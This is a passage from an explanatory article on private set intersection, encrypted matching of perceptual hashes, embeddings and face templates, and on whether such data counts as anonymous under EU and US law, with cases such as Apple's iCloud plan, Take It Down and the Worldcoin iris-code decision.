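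In *Assumption-Free Fuzzy PSI via Predicate Encryption*, Blass and Noubir reduced the traffic instead. They write each 0 in a code as −1, so the Hamming distance can be calculated by multiplying the two codes position by position and adding the products. For 00101 and 10101, the sum is 3, so the distance is (5 − 3) / 2 = 1. One side encrypts its codes so that the other side's keys decrypt them only if this sum falls in the right range. The traffic then grows with the number of codes rather than the number of pairs, but the receiver still has to try every key on every code. Checking 128 items against 131,000 took 90 minutes, with codes of only 16 bits.

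Some protocols avoid comparing all pairs by assuming that the items in a list are far apart. Meng, Wang and colleagues, in *Unbalanced Fuzzy Private Set Intersection for L∞ Distance*, cut the traffic from 16,128 megabytes to 0.35 when comparing a list of about a million items with a list of 32. Their items had two coordinates, like places on a map, whereas a PDQ hash has 256. A photo collection with many shots of the same scene would also violate the assumption that items are far apart.

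Other protocols accept errors. *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2021) proposes private membership computation for messages that the service can't read. The server learns only whether the hash of the user's picture is on its list or, in the approximate version, close to an entry. The approximate version took about 27 seconds for a list of a million images and missed almost 17% of slightly altered pictures.

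### Apple's plan for iCloud photos

In August 2021, Apple announced a PSI system for photos that users upload to iCloud. It used NeuralHash, which is meant to give similar pictures exactly the same code. The protocol therefore only had to check whether two codes were equal, which takes less computation than looking for near matches.

Apple also didn't want a single match to expose anyone. Its variant of PSI attaches to each code encrypted data about the photo, such as a small copy of it. The server can read the data for matching photos only once the number of matches exceeds a threshold, according to the IETF's *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications*.

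Secret sharing makes such a threshold possible. Suppose the threshold is two matches and the decryption key is the number 7. The phone picks a random slope, say 4, and gives each photo one point on the line y = 7 + 4x, such as (1, 11) or (2, 15). The server can unlock a point only if the photo matches. A single point is consistent with any key, so it reveals nothing about the key, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. For a threshold of 30, the phone uses a curve that takes 30 points to determine.

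Counting the matches would still reveal something about users below the threshold, so the full version obscures the count from the server until it passes the threshold. According to Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI*, the phone learns only the threshold and the length of the list, not whether any photo matched.

The critics who made Apple abandon the plan mainly worried about what the list might contain. Hawkes and colleagues describe the fear that Apple or NCMEC, if hacked or pressured by a government, could add hashes targeting particular people or communities. In August 2023, Apple said it couldn't have built the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users".

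### A proposal for Take It Down

Apple's plan would have searched users' own photos for pictures on a list. For Take It Down, Hawkes and colleagues propose using PSI to protect the people who reported the pictures. PSI would compare the reported hashes with the hashes of everything a platform stores, and the platform would learn only the hashes in both sets. A teenager's hash would therefore stay hidden until the photo appeared on the platform.

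They need a protocol that is unbalanced, meaning efficient when one set is much larger than the other, and outsourced, so that a third party such as NCMEC can do most of the computation without seeing the hashes. They knew of no protocol with both properties and left building one to future work. In 2026, Hawkes and Weinert surveyed 20 outsourced protocols in *SoK* (unrelated to the survey of training-data attacks with the same short title) and listed the gaps that remain between outsourced and ordinary PSI.

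Their proposal also has a gap. Ordinary PSI finds only equal hashes, but platforms currently match PDQ hashes that are close but not identical. Platforms would therefore have to use fuzzy PSI, which takes more computation, or miss many altered copies.

NCMEC doesn't appear to have adopted the idea, since its privacy policy still provides for sharing the hashes with platforms. An undated talk announcement from the University of Surrey presents it as a proposal. StopNCII, a similar service for adults, also shares hashes with participating companies, and Hawkes and colleagues don't report any plans for it to use PSI.

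### Searching embeddings and face templates

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It suits embeddings well because cosine similarity needs only multiplication and addition. In the earlier example, Anna's embedding was (0.6, 0.8) and Ben's was (0.8, 0.6). A phone could encrypt Anna's two numbers and send them to a server that holds Ben's. The server multiplies the first encrypted number by 0.8 and the second by 0.6, then adds the results to get an encrypted 0.96, which only the phone can read.

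The server has to do this for every entry, because skipping some would reveal which ones were relevant to the phone's query. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes Apple's search system Wally, which divides the database into clusters of similar entries and searches only some of them, with some loss of accuracy. The choice of clusters could reveal roughly what the photo shows, so Wally adds fake queries, and differential privacy limits what the server can infer from the mixture. Apple's Enhanced Visual Search, which recognises landmarks in users' photos, combines encrypted search and differential privacy in a similar way.

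In these searches, the server can read its own database, which is fine for landmarks but not for private photos. Singhi and colleagues therefore encrypted both the query and the database in a system that checks whether an AI company generated a given picture. The server compares encrypted 96-bit hashes bit by bit, counts the differences and checks each count against a threshold. It then combines the results into a single yes or no, which several parties have to decrypt together.

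| Protocol | Comparison | Total time | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rausch and colleagues | 1 code with 1,000,000, 256 bits | 8.7 seconds | 0.009 milliseconds |
| Blass and Noubir | 128 codes with 131,000, 16 bits | 90 minutes | 0.3 milliseconds |
| Singhi and colleagues | 1 code with 1,000, 96 bits, both sides encrypted | over 100 seconds | over 100 milliseconds |

The machines and code lengths differ, but not by enough to explain the gaps. Singhi and colleagues say their design may be impractical for large databases.

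A server can also store face templates encrypted and compare them with an encrypted template from a camera. The result is an encrypted score that someone has to decrypt. If the server holds the key, a thief who steals the key and the encrypted templates can recover the originals. If the user's phone holds it, the service has to rely on the phone to report the true score. A separate key holder avoids both problems but should release only whether the score passes the threshold. Kim and colleagues needed just 100 scores to estimate a template, and encrypting the calculation would not have prevented this.

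### What encryption leaves open

Even a perfect protocol reveals whether a picture matches, and a picture's presence on the Take It Down list is itself sensitive. The platform has to learn about a match to remove the picture, so no cryptography can hide the match from it.

As with keyed hashes, the blackmailer can also get the answer by uploading the photo to a participating platform and seeing whether it disappears. Rausch and colleagues describe the same problem in humanitarian aid, where someone could try to register under another person's name to learn whether that person already receives help. An organisation could also try long lists of names, and they say only a limit on the number of queries can contain this. Guessing is harder with photos, because nobody can list all possible photos the way they can list names and birth dates. But a platform employee could add any candidate photo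 to the platform's set and see whether it matches.

In most protocols, each side computes its own hashes, so a participant without the photo could enter hashes from a leak. *Half-Moon Cookie* (Zhang, Chakraborti and Reiter, 2026) addresses this for malware lists by computing the hash from the file itself, inside the protocol. For an average email attachment, the standard way of doing this would have taken 231 times as long and used 43,505 times as much traffic. Most fuzzy PSI protocols, including the one by Blass and Noubir, instead assume that both sides follow the rules.

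Encryption can also make it harder to check what is on a list. Apple's users couldn't have seen the hashes, so they couldn't have noticed if someone had added a political poster. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed protocols that let the public verify parts of such a system. Outside groups can certify that they approved the list, the operator can prove that a particular lawful picture isn't on it, and users eventually find out about false matches. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) has a similar goal for checks that tell the user whether a link or picture is harmful. None of this helps if the outside groups are under the same pressure as the operator. The hash function needs checking too. Hawkes and colleagues cite work showing that someone could hide face recognition in a scanning algorithm.

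Every design also depends on someone not misusing a key. Rausch and colleagues split this trust between two servers. They divide each hash into a random code and the difference between that code and the hash. For example, the hash 00101 might become 10011 and 10110, which differ exactly where the hash has a 1. Neither half alone reveals anything about the hash, and the servers can compare hashes without joining the halves. But if the two operators cooperate, or one attacker breaks into both servers, they can rebuild every hash. Singhi and colleagues also spread the trust, using several key holders, and their system fails if enough key holders collude.

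Finally, encryption no longer protects data once the protocol reveals it. In the aid system, the organisations meet to compare the full records of every possible duplicate. Rausch and colleagues therefore aim to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of new registrations. In a batch of 2,000, that rate would still expose about two people who had registered only once. Apple's system would have let the server see the data for matching photos once an account passed the threshold, whether or not the matches were correct. If a service decrypts an embedding or feature map to process it further, anyone who can read the server's memory or logs can attack it as if it had never been encrypted.

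## Deciding whether the result may be called anonymous

A company that has tested its hashes or embeddings still has to decide whether to call them anonymous. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a company that holds only such data needs no consent and doesn't have to delete anything when people ask.

Pseudonymised data generally remains personal data. The company has removed the names or replaced them with codes, but someone can still connect a record to a person using information the company keeps separately.

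Bavaria's data protection authority for private companies sets out the test for identifiability in a decision on iris scans (BayLDA, 2025). Regulators consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. Singling a person out of a group counts as identifying them, even if nobody learns their name. Regulators weigh the cost, the time needed, the available technology and foreseeable progress. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice excluded means that the law prohibits or that are practically impossible because they would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

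Testers can answer much of this with attack results if they also record how much effort the attack took. Testing thousands of candidate photos against a PDQ hash takes minutes on a laptop, and Han and colleagues needed only hours to train their attack on face templates. A regulator would hardly call either effort disproportionate.

### Singling out, linking and inferring

In 2014, the group of regulators that later became the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published an opinion on anonymisation. BayLDA still cites it for the high standard that anonymisation has to meet. It contains three questions:

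- Can someone single out one person's record?
- Can someone link two records about the same person?
- Can someone infer something about the person?

If any answer is yes, the company has to examine the risk of identification closely before it calls the data anonymous. Candidate tests and face searches test whether a person can be singled out, joining two databases tests whether records can be linked, and classifiers and reconstructions test whether information can be inferred. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the attack results, not a ruling.

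| Representation | Singled out? | Linked? | Inferred about? | Likely status in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ hash | yes, by anyone with the photo or a close copy | yes, if two databases cover the same photo | a little: the rough layout, and whatever being on the list implies | personal for anyone who can get the photo or the uploader's details |
| Face template | yes, with a gallery of portraits | yes, even from different photos | yes: sex, age and a likeness | personal, and also biometric |
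| General embedding | yes, by anyone with the photo | yes for the same photo, sometimes for other photos of the person | yes: subject and setting | personal if the photo concerns an identifiable person |
| Photo with blurred faces | often, by a trained program or from clothes and surroundings | often, through other photos of the event | yes: everything still visible | personal unless a strong attack fails |

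The table assumes that the company stores nothing else with the representation, but most services also keep an account number, upload time or file name in the same record. The company can use these to single out and link its users without any attack, so it should check the rest of the record before it tests the hash.

### World's iris codes

World, formerly Worldcoin, gives people a digital proof that they are human and have registered only once, and pays them in cryptocurrency. Its Orb device photographs their eyes and computes an iris code, a string of bits that is similar across photos of the same eye. The system compares each new code with all the stored ones by Hamming distance. An iris code therefore works much like a perceptual hash, but is used to match eyes instead of pictures.

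The Worldcoin Foundation, which was responsible for the data, told BayLDA that the codes weren't personal data because it stored them without names and wanted to know only whether someone had registered before, not who they were. BayLDA replied that telling one person apart from everyone else is already identification. The system decides whether this particular person gets an ID and a payment, so BayLDA found it contradictory to claim that the codes didn't concern identifiable people.

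The foundation also argued that it couldn't reconstruct an iris from a code. BayLDA considered this irrelevant, because any organisation that can compute the code again from a person's eye can use it to identify that person. Proving that templates can't be inverted therefore doesn't prove that they are anonymous. BayLDA's reasoning applies directly to face templates, but less directly to a PDQ hash, which identifies a picture that an attacker must still link to a person.

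The foundation said that outsiders had neither the Orb nor its secret algorithm. BayLDA answered that World had only slightly adapted a standard method, that an employee or hacker could disclose the changes, and that an approximate copy of a code would be enough. The leaks of PhotoDNA and NeuralHash support its point about disclosure. BayLDA also thought that World could compute iris codes from sharp photos on social media. The foundation had argued that ordinary pictures contain too little detail, since the Orb uses high-resolution infrared cameras. An experiment could have settled that question, but BayLDA relied on an argument about image quality.

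In May 2024, World replaced each stored code with two shares, random-looking numbers that two companies store separately. Each company calculates a partial distance, and the two results together give the Hamming distance, as in some forms of encrypted matching. The foundation regarded this as anonymisation. BayLDA called it pseudonymisation at most, for several reasons:

- Both companies had to follow the foundation's instructions, and the foundation could change the contracts that restricted merging the shares.
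- Both used the same cloud provider, so one break-in might expose both shares.
- The foundation could still recognise returning people every day without merging anything.

BayLDA left open whether the answer would change if a truly independent organisation controlled some of the shares.

According to BayLDA's *First results of the "Worldcoin" investigation* (2024), World has to offer a proper way to delete data, obtain explicit consent for certain steps, and delete some records it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. BayLDA also reprimanded World for storing iris codes as plain text until May 2024.

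Damien Kieran, chief privacy officer of the technology's developer, Tools for Humanity, replied that the decision concerned old processes. Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator* reports that Kieran said World now splits each code into three pieces. He was only partly right, because BayLDA's orders also cover the two-share system. In a Euronews interview (2024), Kieran warned that without a clear definition of anonymisation "we lose perhaps our most powerful tool" for protecting privacy.

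World appealed to a court in Ansbach in December 2024 and may continue operating in the meantime, according to DL News' *Sam Altman’s World pauses operations in Germany as company overhauls iris-scanning stations*. The appeal still appears to be undecided.

### The same data in different hands

Nine months after the World decision, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) on whether data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The case began with the 2017 rescue of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with random codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes to names (datenschutz notizen, *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU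 judgement*).

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments. A lower court annulled that finding in 2023, and the Court of Justice overturned the annulment. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises the ruling in three points. An opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. Pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for the recipient. The duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects the data, so the SRB couldn't avoid it by arguing that Deloitte couldn't identify anyone.

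Whether data is anonymous for a recipient depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*. A hash or template comes from the photo itself, so any recipient with the right program can test photos against it. This weakens a company's argument that the hashes it sends out are anonymous for its partners. Deloitte, by contrast, couldn't test a list of names against a random code, because the code contains nothing about a name.

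Suppose a European service like Take It Down sends platforms only PDQ hashes. A platform without the photo probably can't tell who reported it. But once the hash matches an upload, the platform has the picture and the account that posted it. Since it receives the hash in order to find that picture, it would struggle to argue that identification is unlikely. A recipient of face templates would have an even weaker case, because it could search public portraits with the same encoder.

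The ruling probably wouldn't help World much either, because the foundation itself used the codes to recognise people. It might help an independent organisation that held one share and couldn't obtain the others.

### Guidelines and a proposed new definition

The EDPB (2025) adopted guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025 and opened them to public comment. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025), pseudonymised data remains personal if someone could attribute it to an individual using additional information. The guidelines predate the SRB ruling, which requires a closer look at what each recipient can do. The consultation has closed, but it is unclear from the listing of EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) whether a final version exists. The board has also drafted guidelines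 on anonymisation, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mentioned in October 2026.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR so that information would no longer be personal data for a company that lacks reasonable means to identify the person, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains. Under that wording, a company could store embeddings outside the GDPR if it couldn't identify anyone from them, even if a thief with better reference photos could.

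The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the new definition, and the member states rejected it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. That position keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). An earlier Council paper would have moved the "reasonably likely" test from the GDPR's introductory recitals into its binding articles.

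By late October, the European Parliament hadn't agreed on its own position, and its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Until the two institutions agree, the existing definition applies.

### Hashes and templates in the United States

In *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, rejects the claim that hashing makes data anonymous. Klie (2024), in *Hashing Doesn't Make Data Anonymous, FTC Rules*, quotes the agency's standard that "data is only anonymous when it can never be associated back to a person". Taken literally, this is stricter than the EU test, which disregards far-fetched means of identifying someone.

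The FTC was writing about hashed email addresses, phone numbers and user IDs. The same input always gives the same hash, so companies can use the hash to follow someone from one database to another. JD Supra's *Hashing Doesn't Mean De-Identifying* mentions BetterHelp, an online counselling service, whose users' email addresses could be recovered by the company that received the hashes. Photos are harder to guess than email addresses, but their hashes can also be used to link records.

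The FTC's post isn't a statute, and companies may still use hashes. The legal risk comes from what they tell users, because the FTC compares what companies promise about privacy with what they do and can act against deceptive promises.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's iris or face geometry, and it lets people sue them directly. The law excludes photographs but covers information derived from such a scan if a company uses it to identify someone. Similarly, under the GDPR a photo becomes biometric data only when a company processes it with technology that allows unique identification. A stored face template would normally fall under both laws.

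In 2024, however, the US Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled for Meta in a case brought by a man who didn't use Facebook. Friends had uploaded photos of him, and Facebook had computed a "face signature", a string of numbers, to compare with its users' face templates. The court decided that this signature wasn't a biometric identifier because it couldn't identify him. Mintz's *String Of Numbers Or Identifier* (2024) calls the ruling a significant win for technology companies.

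The court relied partly on evidence that nobody could reverse engineer a signature. Attacks on face templates now make that doubtful as a general assumption, and BayLDA didn't consider reversibility decisive anyway. But Facebook discarded the signatures almost immediately and had no template of the man to compare them with. The ruling therefore offers little legal support to a company that stores templates to recognise people.

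Where a company stores the templates also matters. IAPP's *Court rules Apple's facial fingerprint tools comply with BIPA* reports that the court found Apple neither possessed nor collected users' face and fingerprint templates, because Apple keeps them on the user's own phone.

### What a service could tell its users

A defensible statement specifies who can do what with the representation and stays true even if someone invents a better attack. Take It Down's promise that images cannot be reverse engineered fails the second condition. The table gives alternatives for a service that stores PDQ hashes and sends them to platforms. Each sentence in the right-hand column is true only if the service works as described.

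| Wording to avoid | Wording the service could defend |
|---|---|
| "Your hash is anonymous." | "The hash is a code made from your photo. Anyone who has the photo or a close copy can check whether it matches a hash on our list." |
| "Nobody can recreate your photo from the hash." | "The hash doesn't contain enough information to restore your exact photo. Someone might be able to work out rough shapes from it, and methods may improve." |
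| "The hash matches only your photo." | "The hash also matches resized and lightly edited copies. In rare cases, it may match a different picture." |
| "We share no personal data." | "We send the hash to the companies listed here. We don't send them your name, email address or file name." |
| "Nobody can trace the hash to you." | "We protect the hash as personal data. You can ask us to delete it, and we will tell the companies that received it to do the same." |
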